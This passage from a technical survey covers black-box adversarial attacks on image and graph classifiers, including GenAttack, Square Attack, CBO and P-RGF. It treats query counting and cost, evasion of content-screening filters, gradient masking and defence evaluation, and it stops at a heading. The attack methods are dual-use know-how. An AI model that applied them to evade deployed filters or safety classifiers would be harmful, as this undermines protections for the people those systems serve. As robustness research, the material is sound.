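The black-box attack did more damage at every budget, even though PRBCD could use the network's weights. One reason is that links interact, while a gradient measures each link's effect separately. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found pairs of links that each hurt the classifier when flipped alone but helped it when flipped together. In attacks on single nodes, PRBCD did better with a budget of one link, where there are no interactions, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten links, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

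The choice of fitness function mattered even more. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) had already tried a genetic algorithm, with the network's loss as the fitness. The loss can keep rising after a node is misclassified, so the search can use its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. EvA uses accuracy itself, which has no gradient to follow. At a budget of 10%, a basic version using the loss reduced accuracy only to 76.9%. Using accuracy as the fitness reduced it to 48.3%, and adding the better mutation reduced it to 42.0%. When the target is a single node, accuracy can only be 0 or 100%, so EvA uses a margin instead.

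Some of EvA's damage comes from changes that a defender might notice. When neither attack could increase any node's number of links by more than half, accuracy at a 10% budget fell to 56.1% under EvA and 64.4% under the version of PRBCD made for this limit. The gap between them was half as large as without the limit.

EvA also needs a lot of computation. A population of 1,024 running for 500 steps evaluates about half a million altered graphs, while PRBCD takes about 600 gradient steps. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations can be unrealistic for an attacker. On a much larger citation network, PRBCD did slightly better than EvA at a budget of 1%. EvA took the lead when they split the attacked nodes into groups and ran it on each group in turn. Splitting also helped PRBCD, but EvA stayed ahead.

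## Counting and comparing queries

Most published query counts are means or medians over successful attacks. A failed attack has no natural count because it runs until its query budget is used up. Researchers usually leave failed attacks out, which can make a weak attack appear to need few queries.

### What the averages leave out

Suppose two attacks try the same five images, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image.

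| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Image 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Image 3 | failed | 900 |
| Image 4 | failed | 2,000 |
| Image 5 | failed | failed |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Mean over successes | 25 | 735 |
| Median over successes | 25 | 463 |
| Mean over all runs | 6,010 | 2,588 |

Attack B needs fewer queries than attack A on both images that A solves, and it solves two more. Its mean query count over successes is 29 times A's because the two extra images were hard. The median over successes has the same flaw, since it can also rise when an attack solves additional hard images.

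The mean over all runs charges each failure the full budget. If s is the success rate, m the mean over successes and Q the budget, it equals

s·m + (1 − s)·Q.

A curve of success against queries contains more information than any of these averages. For every q, it gives the share of images the attack has solved within q queries. Attack A reaches 40% at 30 queries and stays there, while attack B reaches 40% at 25 queries, 60% at 900 and 80% at 2,000. The median over successes is the number of queries at which the curve reaches half its final height, and the mean over all runs is the area between the curve and the 100% line, up to the budget.

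Label-only attacks that start from an image with the wrong label, such as the Boundary Attack, need a different measure. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports the average L2 distance from the original image after a fixed number of queries, and the area under the curve of distance against queries.

### The one-pixel test

Roith and colleagues report both kinds of mean for their one-pixel attacks, which shows how much the choice matters on real images. The table covers attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries.

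| Optimizer | Success rate | Mean over successes | Median over successes | Mean over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate, Cauchy steps | 4.3% | 32 | 28 | 9,571 |
| Consensus-based optimization (CBO) | 7.5% | 1,131 | 260 | 9,325 |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 1,367 | 503 | 9,378 |
| NES | 2.5% | 1,543 | 1,225 | 9,835 |

Counting only successful runs, the single-candidate search is 35 times as fast as CBO. Over all runs it is slightly slower, because it fails more often. The two means over all runs are close because failed runs account for nearly all of each. For the single-candidate search, successful runs contribute only 1.4 queries to its mean of 9,571.

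Dividing the mean number of queries over all runs by the success rate gives the number of queries per solved image. This is about 223,000 for the single-candidate search and 124,000 for CBO, so CBO needs 44% fewer queries per solved image. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues use a similar ratio to compare how hard different networks are to attack, but they divide the mean over successful runs by the success rate. In the one-pixel test, their ratio would make the single-candidate search look 20 times better than CBO, because it leaves out the queries used in failed runs.

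But an attacker can stop before using the whole budget. Based on the medians, the single-candidate search had solved about 2.2% of the images within 28 queries, and CBO about 3.8% within 260. An attacker who stopped at those points would need at most about 1,300 queries per solved image with the single-candidate search and 6,900 with CBO. Running the single-candidate search briefly on each image therefore suits an attacker who has thousands of images and needs only a few of them to work. CBO offers a better chance of changing the label of one particular image.

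The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking by a wide margin. When the same optimizers searched low-frequency waves on ImageNet, CBO averaged 1,175 queries over its successes and NES 3,418. Over all runs, CBO averaged 8,243 and NES 5,443. Roith and colleagues advise using the figures for all runs when success rates differ this much. But a version of CBO that changed one wave at a time averaged 4,757 queries over all runs, fewer than NES, even though it failed on more images. Its successes took few enough queries to offset the extra failures at that budget, but with a budget of a million queries, the failures would have raised its mean far more.

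### What has to match

*Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) collects results for 20 black-box attacks and examines which can be fairly compared. For each success rate, it states which of three conditions an attack must meet to count as a success: a wrong label, a limited number of queries and a limited perturbation. The Square Attack and ZO-ADMM are both score-based, but their success rates are not directly comparable. The Square Attack's 92.2% on Inception-v3 was measured under an L2 bound, while the 100% the paper cites for ZO-ADMM counts every misclassified image, however large its perturbation.

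These three conditions are only a start. Two attacks can both have a bound and differ greatly in its size. Mahmood and colleagues also classify the Square Attack as having no query limit, although its ImageNet runs stopped at 10,000. Before comparing two counts, a reader should check at least the following:

- The norm. The Square Attack averages 197 queries on Inception-v3 with an L∞ bound of 0.05, and 1,100 with an L2 bound of 5.
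- The size of the bound. In BlackboxBench, the Parsimonious attack, which switches blocks of pixels between the two extremes of the bound, succeeded on 27% of images at 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255.
- The choice of target. P-RGF, an attack that gets help from a surrogate model, averages 328 queries on ResNet-34 when any wrong label will do and 5,498 when the attacker picks the label.
- The network. PPBA, a random search, averages 481 queries on ResNet-50 with a success rate of 96.6%. On Inception-v3, it averages 1,026 and succeeds on only 67.9% of images. Zheng and colleagues found that the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder for most attacks than ResNet-50.
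- The budget. In the one-pixel test, differential evolution averaged 34,420 queries over all runs on AlexNet and 9,063 on VGG-16, although it solved more images on AlexNet. The budget on AlexNet was four times as large.
- Clean-up queries, which go into shrinking the perturbation after the first success. Counting them reverses the order of POBA-GA and AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10.

The feedback an attacker receives also matters, but more feedback has not always meant better results. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found little work on attackers who see the probabilities of only the few most likely classes. They adapted existing methods into the best attack so far for that setting. It still did worse than attacks that see only the top label, even though an attacker could ignore the probabilities and use one of those attacks. A difference between two query counts may therefore reflect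 how much work researchers have put into each setting.

The number of images limits what a comparison can show. CBO's 7.5% and differential evolution's 7.1% in the one-pixel test amount to 75 and 71 images out of 1,000, which is no real difference. GenAttack's 100% success on ImageNet comes from 100 images. If its true failure rate were 3%, a random sample of 100 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. A thousand images seem to be enough for a stable ranking. When Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, the attacks kept the same order with little variation, though the counts for individual images varied widely.

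### GenAttack in other people's hands

In the GenAttack paper's comparisons, GenAttack needed far fewer queries than ZOO and about as many as NES. Stronger rivals appeared in 2019. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, compared GenAttack with two of them, the Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack, and with their own new attack. Their second comparison, in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020), used a different network and added a fifth attack.

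The five attacks search in different ways. The Parsimonious attack starts with every value of the perturbation at −ε and switches blocks to +ε when that helps. Like the Square Attack, it tries only the corners of the allowed box. Frank-Wolfe estimates the gradient from random directions and uses momentum. The attack by Ughi and colleagues uses BOBYQA, an existing optimizer that fits a simple model to the scores and looks for the model's best point.

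With a linear model, BOBYQA needs one query at the current point and one for each variable. On the four-pixel classifier from the GenAttack example, five queries are enough:

| Change from the original | Φ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | – |
| Pixel 1 up by 0.03 | −0.48 | 4 |
| Pixel 2 up by 0.03 | −0.66 | −2 |
| Pixel 3 up by 0.03 | −0.57 | 1 |
| Pixel 4 up by 0.03 | −0.69 | −3 |

The fitted model is exact here, and its best point within the bound is the successful perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). A real network is only roughly linear over short distances, so the attack limits each step and updates the model as it goes. It handles 50 variables at a time. On a large image, each variable controls a block of pixels, and the attack later moves to smaller blocks. In this linear form, the attack is close to ZOO's coordinate-by-coordinate estimate, but it uses one query per variable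 instead of two and takes much larger steps.

All the attacks were targeted and used an L∞ bound. For the second comparison, Ughi and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks, some trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, they took 100 images and tried all nine wrong labels on each, for 900 attacks at each bound, with a budget of 3,000 queries. On ImageNet, they ran between 160 and 200 attacks at each bound, with a budget of 15,000 queries. They ran the released code for the competing methods with the recommended settings.

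GenAttack had the lowest success rate of the five in every setting except ImageNet with a bound of 0.1, the loosest tested, where it beat Frank-Wolfe. Ughi and colleagues plot GenAttack's success rates without stating them, but their other numbers limit how well it could have done compared with the Square Attack. On the undefended ImageNet network at a bound of 0.05, the Square Attack's success rate was 1.66 times that of Frank-Wolfe. Since GenAttack did worse than Frank-Wolfe there, the Square Attack must have succeeded on at least 1.66 times as many images as GenAttack.

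The other three attacks had closer success rates. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network at a bound of 0.05, the Square Attack succeeded in 97% of cases within 1,000 queries, the Parsimonious attack in 94% and BOBYQA in 88%. At a bound of 0.005, about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, the Square Attack succeeded in 20% of cases within 3,000 queries, and the other two in about 13%. On the undefended ImageNet network, the Parsimonious attack trailed the Square Attack by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

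GenAttack came last despite its published success rate of 100%, and the query limit explains much of the difference. Its original tests on ImageNet allowed a million queries per image, and half of its successes took more than 11,081. With a limit of 15,000, it would have failed on many of the images that it eventually solved.

GenAttack's starting noise also averages only half the size the bound allows, while the Square and Parsimonious attacks start at the bound. Ughi and colleagues conclude that attacks confined to the corners of the allowed region generally work better.

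The test is somewhat biased against GenAttack, because Ughi and colleagues tuned BOBYQA but not GenAttack, whose recommended settings come from tests that allowed far more queries. GenAttack might have done better if its mutations had shrunk faster. But Ughi and colleagues have no obvious stake in how GenAttack compares with the Square Attack, and the gap between those two is wide.

Ughi and colleagues' case for their own attack, BOBYQA, is weaker. In the first comparison, which used Inception-v3 and a small CIFAR-10 network, BOBYQA did best at tight bounds. On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.02, it solved 1.15 times as many cases as the Square Attack. Ughi and colleagues argue that simple searches suit loose bounds and model-based ones suit tight bounds. This makes sense because a linear model is more accurate in a small box. In the second comparison, however, the Square Attack led on the undefended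 CIFAR-10 network even at 0.005. BOBYQA led again at tight bounds when the attacks could change only the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pixels with the most local contrast. Ughi and colleagues had dropped GenAttack and Frank-Wolfe by then.

BlackboxBench includes 16 score-based attacks, but not GenAttack or any particle swarm attack. The closest match is NES, which succeeded on 79% of images at the loosest bound, 32/255, while every other attack succeeded on all of them. This suggests that GenAttack would also rank low, but it doesn't show how low.

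### Borrowing a gradient

The attacks at the top of BlackboxBench combine queries with a surrogate model. Even a poor surrogate can save thousands of queries. Testing k random directions in a space of d dimensions captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. Suppose the surrogate's gradient points only loosely the same way as the target's and captures 10% of its length. On a 299 by 299 colour image, an attacker would need

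k = 0.1² × 268,203 ≈ 2,682

random directions to do as well. At two queries per direction, that is 5,364 queries, whereas the surrogate's gradient takes none.

P-RGF mixes the two sources of information. It tests directions of the form

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r,

where v is the direction of the surrogate's gradient, r is a random direction perpendicular to it, and both have length 1. If λ is near 1, the attack mostly follows the surrogate. If λ is near 0, it is close to ordinary gradient estimation, so a misleading surrogate need not ruin the attack.

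Suya and colleagues divide these hybrid attacks into two groups. Some use the surrogates to find a better starting image or better directions to sample. Others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogates, by training them further or by adjusting the weight given to each one in a group. An attacker who adjusts only the weights given to 20 surrogates has 20 numbers to search, fewer than in almost any search over pixels.

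Several attacks learn a search space in advance. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes three of them:

- CG-Attack models the distribution of adversarial perturbations for a given image. It carries some of the model's parameters over from surrogates and adjusts the rest by querying the target.
- DifAttack trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images, so that it can separate the features that fool a classifier from those that determine how the image looks. It then searches only the first kind.
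- AdvFlow uses a generative model instead of a surrogate classifier, and adjusts it with NES.

Zheng and colleagues found that most score-based attacks before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries, but not both. Hybrid attacks then improved both. The best hybrid was MCG, with PRGF (their spelling of P-RGF) close behind. Among attacks without a surrogate, the Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. At a bound of 1/255, MCG and the Square Attack both have a success rate of 31% in their figures, although Zheng and colleagues write that hybrids did better at every bound.

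Published query counts rank P-RGF and the Square Attack differently from BlackboxBench, which runs all the attacks in one framework. On ResNet-50 with an L∞ bound of 0.05, P-RGF's published average is 388 queries, more than five times the Square Attack's 73. In BlackboxBench, P-RGF comes out ahead. A better surrogate or a later version of P-RGF could explain the difference.

A surrogate also changes what the attacker has to know. Suya and colleagues added surrogates to a baseline that had performed worse than a newer hybrid attack, and overturned the original claim. If the attacker trains the surrogate by querying the target, the count should include those queries. Labelling 10,000 training images adds 10,000 queries to an attack on one image, but only ten per image to an attack on 1,000. Ughi and colleagues make the same point about early surrogate attacks, which work well for producing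 many adversarial examples but waste queries when producing only one.

### How low have the counts gone?

The table gives average queries for untargeted attacks with an L∞ bound of 0.05. In all these attacks, the attacker sees the classifier's scores.

| Attack | First published | Surrogate needed | Target | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 2019 | Yes | ResNet-34 | 27 |
| Square Attack | 2019 | No | VGG-16 | 31 |
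| CBO with random squares | 2026 | No | VGG-16 | 40 |
| Square Attack | 2019 | No | ResNet-50 | 73 |
| CBO with random squares | 2026 | No | ResNet-50 | 96 |

TREMBA uses a surrogate to train a network that generates perturbations, then searches over that network's short internal code. In 2026, Roith and colleagues reported an average of 40 queries on VGG-16, their lowest for any version of CBO. The Square Attack needed fewer in 2019.

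The Square Attack's median on VGG-16 is already one query, so this task leaves little room for improvement. Targeted attacks are a better test of a search method, and a surrogate can greatly reduce the number of queries they need. TREMBA, which uses a surrogate, averages 443 queries for targeted attacks on ResNet-34. In the targeted tests by Roith and colleagues, NES averaged 5,931 queries on ResNet-50, a similar but not identical network.

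Label-only attacks still use more queries. The 2025 ray-search attack sees only the target's labels, but it also has a surrogate model. It starts from a direction that a white-box attack found on the surrogate, which makes it effective with budgets as small as 1,000 queries. One version measures the distance to the decision boundary along each direction by binary search. Another uses a single query to check whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer.

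### What a query costs

Google's Cloud Vision service has long listed a price of $1.50 per 1,000 images for labelling, with the first 1,000 each month free. The table applies that rate, ignoring the free images, to three median query counts from the GenAttack paper. The times are based on an assumed response time of 0.2 seconds per query.

| Attack | Median queries | Price | One query at a time | One batch at a time |
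|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack, CIFAR-10 | 804 | $1.21 | 3 minutes | 32 seconds |
| GenAttack, ImageNet | 11,081 | $16.62 | 37 minutes | 7 minutes |
| ZOO, ImageNet | 2,611,456 | $3,917 | 6 days | 34 minutes |

The last column assumes that the attacker can send a whole generation of GenAttack, or all 256 queries of a ZOO batch, at once. ZOO then takes only about five times as long as GenAttack on ImageNet, although it uses 236 times as many queries. If the service accepted no more than 30 images a second, ZOO would need about 24 hours. When queries can be sent in parallel, population methods have an advantage over the Square Attack, which needs the result of one square before it can try the next.

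These prices are for a median success, so they again leave out failures. GenAttack had none, but ZOO failed on 82 of its 100 ImageNet images. If each failure took at least as many queries as the median success, ZOO's failures add at least 11.9 million queries for each successful attack, or about $17,800 at the same rate.

The attacker's computing time also matters, particularly for attacks that rely on surrogates. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues argue that a practical attacker cares about success within a given time. When they gave each attack the same amount of time, the faster ones completed more steps and reached higher success rates.

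Some queries may cost far more than the listed price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider systems that screen out harmful content or malware. Such a system may slow down or suspend an account that submits material it recognizes as bad. They therefore argue for counting flagged queries separately, because a flagged query costs the attacker more than one that passes. In its simplest form, the total cost is

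cost = a · (all queries) + b · (flagged queries),

where a is the ordinary price of a query and b is the extra cost of being flagged.

If a filter closed an account after ten flagged images and a new account cost $1, b would be $0.10. GenAttack starts from an image that the filter recognizes and stops at its first success, so nearly all of its 11,081 queries would be flagged. The attacker would pay about $17 for the queries and $1,108 for accounts. An attack that used 50,000 queries but had only 1% of them flagged would cost $75 for the queries and $50 for accounts.

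## What these attacks show about defended models

A defence can make adversarial examples rarer or merely harder to find. Researchers judge a defence by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the bound. Except for a few defences with proofs, nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

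A successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists, so the accuracy left after an attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are no adversarial examples, because a better search might find one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that this favours the attacker, who needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method can work.

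Researchers who run several attacks should combine the results image by image. Suppose that, out of ten images, a gradient attack breaks images 1 to 4 and a genetic algorithm breaks images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but only four images survive both, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences do this:

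- The defence includes a step such as rounding, whose derivative is zero or doesn't exist.
- The classifier behaves randomly, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- The defence passes the image through a long loop of computations, and backpropagation through the loop gives numbers too small or too large to use.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masking gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

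One sign of gradient masking is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack under the same bound. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, plus the gradient, so if its attack does worse, the gradient is probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs: one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger bound doesn't raise the success rate, and an unbounded attack still fails on some images.

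Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, shows how a black-box attack can reveal that a white-box test was too weak. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the attacker can no longer follow a gradient back to the pixel. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.031, a version that also used adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its creators' white-box attack. Its accuracy was only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network, which should have been a warning. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

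According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a defence that does very well against white-box attacks and fairly well against black-box ones probably combines masking with some real robustness.

The absence of these signs doesn't rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. The paper compares the network with and without noise on 100 ImageNet classes, with perturbations bounded by 4/255. Under a standard gradient attack, the noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

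Automated checks help find gradient masking, but they miss some cases. One check in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. Twelve is a small sample, and researchers can only test a check on masking they already know about.

### GenAttack against defences

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on four defences. The table includes their results on undefended classifiers for comparison. All the attacks are targeted.

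| Defence | Dataset | ε | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |
| Reduced bit depth | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |
| None | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Reduced bit depth | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
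| Total variance minimization | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 5,888 × 32 = 188,416 |

Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples built against other networks to the training data. It was the most effective defence against transferred examples in a 2017 competition. But GenAttack doesn't depend on transfer, because it queries the target directly. The defence roughly doubled the median number of queries and stopped the attack on only 5 of the 100 images.

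Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on every image, so the gradient still worked and this result is not evidence of masking. The defended network still had many adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence adds no robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. By that standard, the extra queries don't count as robustness either, although they matter to an attacker who pays for each query.

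The other three defences transform the image before the model classifies it. Reducing the bit depth rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimization drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest by solving an optimization problem.

The tests with JPEG compression and total variance minimization used a bound of 0.15, which is three times the usual one and about 38 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Alzantot and colleagues don't report GenAttack's results on undefended classifiers at that bound. The attack would presumably need fewer queries there than at 0.05, so JPEG compression probably increased the number of queries by more than the ratio of 23,822 to 11,081 suggests. The tests also don't show how well JPEG compression would protect a classifier at 0.05.

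The result for total variance minimization has another weakness. Alzantot and colleagues did not retrain the classifier on reconstructed images, so the defence cut accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%. A working version of the defence would include this retraining, and their test doesn't show whether that version would be easier or harder to attack.

### Is gradient-free search impervious to masking?

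Alzantot and colleagues credit these results to GenAttack's gradient-free, population-based search, which they call "impervious" to gradient manipulation. They add that black-box attacks using gradient estimates, including ZOO and the NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues, can't be applied directly to non-differentiable defences.

For ZOO, this is close to the truth. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on. A value of 0.345 becomes 2/7, or 0.286. ZOO tests 0.3449 and 0.3451, which both round to 0.286, so it measures a slope of zero. A pair of values this close together falls on two sides of a rounding threshold only about once in 700 tries. When that does happen, ZOO divides a large jump by 0.0002 and gets an enormous slope. (On ImageNet it changes patches of pixels together, which makes a jump more likely but no easier to interpret.)

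GenAttack's mutations are larger, up to 0.02 at the start of an ImageNet attack. Rounding removes most small changes, but it enlarges those that cross a rounding threshold. For example, a mutation that raises the same value to 0.365 takes it past the threshold at 0.357, so it rounds to 0.429. The classifier's input then changes by 0.143, nearly three times the bound.

NES should also be able to attack such a defence, since it never differentiates the classifier. With noise of width 0.001 on 268,203 values, about 1,500 values cross a threshold in each query. NES averages the scores of random samples around an image, and this average changes smoothly as the image changes, even though each sample's score changes in jumps. The estimates might still be noisy, and wider noise might work better. Alzantot and colleagues tested only ZOO, which succeeded on 8% of ImageNet images with reduced bit depth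 and on none with JPEG compression. ZOO failed on 82% of images even without a defence, so masking can't explain most of its failures.

White-box attackers can get past the same transformations. Athalye and colleagues note that a transformation g is useful only if it leaves the image nearly unchanged, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then run the image through g as usual but treat g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

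gradient of J(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of J at the point g(x).

For randomized transformations, the attacker also averages over several random draws. On ImageNet, this attack broke reduced bit depth, JPEG compression and total variance minimization with a targeted success rate of 100%. GenAttack therefore probably failed on 11% of the JPEG images because its search fell short, although the two tests measured perturbations differently. GenAttack has the advantage of needing no knowledge of the transformation, whereas the white-box attacker has to identify the step that breaks the gradient and find a substitute for it.

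GenAttack is vulnerable to a defence that flattens the scores themselves. If a classifier rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, candidates with target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 both score 0.00. Without rounding, the better candidate would have been ten times as likely to become a parent, but the log-odds used for selection are undefined at zero, so selection can't favour it. The extreme case is a classifier that returns only its label.

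Even mildly flat scores slow a search. Roith and colleagues compared two ways of keeping diagonal CMA-ES within the bound on CIFAR-10. One let candidates move outside the bound and clipped them only before each query, so many different candidates became the same image and received the same score. This version averaged 984 queries and failed in 0.5% of attacks, while the other averaged 840 and never failed. The comparison involved no defence, and a defender could deliberately make the scores much flatter.

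### Paying for randomness

A randomized defence gives the same image a different score each time, so a poor candidate can become the elite through one lucky score, and a good one can lose its place. Alzantot and colleagues therefore queried the classifier 32 times for each candidate and averaged the fitness, which shrinks the random error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

Suppose that the random error in a single query has a standard deviation of 1, and that one candidate is truly better than another by 0.2. With one query each, the attacker ranks them correctly 56% of the time, barely better than chance. With 32 queries each, this rises to still only 79%, and each comparison takes 32 times as many queries. The resulting median of 188,416 queries exceeds the paper's limit of 100,000 for CIFAR-10, so in this test the limit presumably counts candidates rather than queries.

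Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as a success. Alzantot and colleagues required the target label three times in a row. An image that gets the target label 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing this test, and the attack can try again with later candidates. Requiring ten out of ten would cut the chance to 11%. Athalye and colleagues used this stricter rule against another defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image. By averaging gradients over the random choices, they reached 100% targeted success on ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 0.031. Randomness makes both gradient-based and black-box attacks need more computation, but the black-box attacker also needs more queries, which a service can count and limit.

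### Binary and compressed networks

Networks that run in cars or on phones and other small devices are often compressed. In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether compression affects robustness by comparing ordinary networks with pruned, distilled and binary ones. The pruned networks had lost half their connections or filters, the distilled networks had learned from another network's probabilities, and the binary networks had weights and internal signals limited to +1 and −1. None of the networks had been trained against adversarial examples.

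On CIFAR-10, GenAttack quickly broke the ordinary, pruned and distilled networks, while the binary ones held up much better. The ImageNet results are less favourable to binary networks. The table shows the results after 200 generations of six candidates, with a bound of 8/255. XNOR-Net and ABC-Net are two ways of making a network binary.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Images given the target label |
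|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| ResNet-18, pruned | 67.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-18, XNOR-Net | 49.1% | 13.1% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-18, simplest ABC-Net | 51.1% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

GenAttack almost never made the binary networks output its target label, but it did make them misclassify inputs. XNOR-Net lost 73% of its original accuracy, about the same as ResNet-50's 72%. Among the binary networks, only ABC-Net kept a larger share of its accuracy than ResNet-50, and its advantage was modest.

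The attack also used few queries. Two hundred generations take about 1,000 queries, and even the longest ImageNet runs, at 1,000 generations, took about 5,000. GenAttack's successful attacks on an undefended ImageNet network took a median of 11,081 queries, with a looser bound on the perturbation. More generations might not have helped against ABC-Net, though. Its accuracy was 17.6% after 200 generations and 17.7% after 400, and the share of images given the target label rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%.

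This looks like a search with too little information to guide it. An internal signal in a binary network stays the same until its input crosses a threshold, so many small mutations may have little effect on the scores. Vemparala and colleagues suggest instead that binary networks rely on smaller regions of the image, which an attacker is less likely to hit. Their evidence is a set of heat maps for one picture of a car under a different attack.

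Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack easily broke all the CIFAR-10 networks, including the binary ones. It has no fixed bound on perturbation size, so it may have used larger perturbations than GenAttack. Still, GenAttack's failure against the binary networks is weak evidence that they are robust. Their resistance to simpler gradient attacks is not much better evidence. Training a binary network requires an artificial substitute for the derivative of its thresholds, and Vemparala and colleagues note that this also makes white-box attacks harder.

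By contrast, the distilled networks held out longer than the ordinary ones against standard gradient attacks, but GenAttack broke them easily. Vemparala and colleagues explain that distillation made the networks' probabilities so extreme that the gradient of the usual loss almost vanished. This fits gradient masking, one sign of which is that black-box attacks succeed more than gradient attacks, although the bounds differed between attacks. GenAttack's log-odds remain informative when probabilities are tiny, as long as the probabilities are not rounded.

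### Training on strong adversarial examples

Adversarial training in its strongest form uses adversarial examples built against the network itself. For each training image x with label y, it looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss J, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the bound, takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient and clips the result to the bound after each step. As the weights change, it builds new examples against the updated network. In ensemble adversarial training, by contrast, the network learns from examples that fool other networks and may still have many weaknesses of its own.

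Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for this method. Their attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47% with a perturbation bound of 0.031, in line with the published results, and they believe the defence doesn't mask gradients. They caution that training on L∞ perturbations alone gives only limited protection against perturbations bounded in other norms.

The best long-running test is the MNIST challenge, a public contest to attack a network trained in this way, with perturbations bounded by 0.3. Roith and colleagues attacked the network with consensus-based optimization (CBO) and collected results from earlier attacks on it. All the attacks are untargeted.

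| Attack | Access | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | White-box | 88.0% |
| Square Attack | Black-box | 88.25% |
| CBO | Black-box | 88.53% |
| PGD | White-box | 89.62% |
| White-box challenge winner, 2017 | White-box | 89.62% |
| SignHunter | Black-box | 91.47% |
| Black-box challenge winner | Black-box | 92.76% |

The Square Attack and CBO each had up to a million queries per image, the first in 50 restarts of 20,000 queries and the second in five runs of between 10,000 and 400,000. On an undefended MNIST network with the same bound, GenAttack succeeded on every image with a median of 996 queries, in the harder targeted task, which requires a specific wrong label. The Square Attack and CBO had about a thousand times as many queries, and any wrong label counted as success, but they still left more than 88% of the images correctly classified.

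Both black-box attacks beat PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking. But the gap between PGD and the Square Attack is only 1.37 percentage points, or 137 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 13 points between the transferred examples and the white-box attack on thermometer encoding. Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO can beat gradient-based methods in this case. It did beat PGD, but the Guided Local Attack, which also has access to the weights, did better than both black-box attacks. PGD therefore misses a few adversarial examples, and the best upper limit on robust accuracy in the table is 88.0%. Combining the attacks image by image might lower it further.

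Ughi and colleagues also included networks trained to resist attack in their comparison, and GenAttack came last in nearly every setting.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

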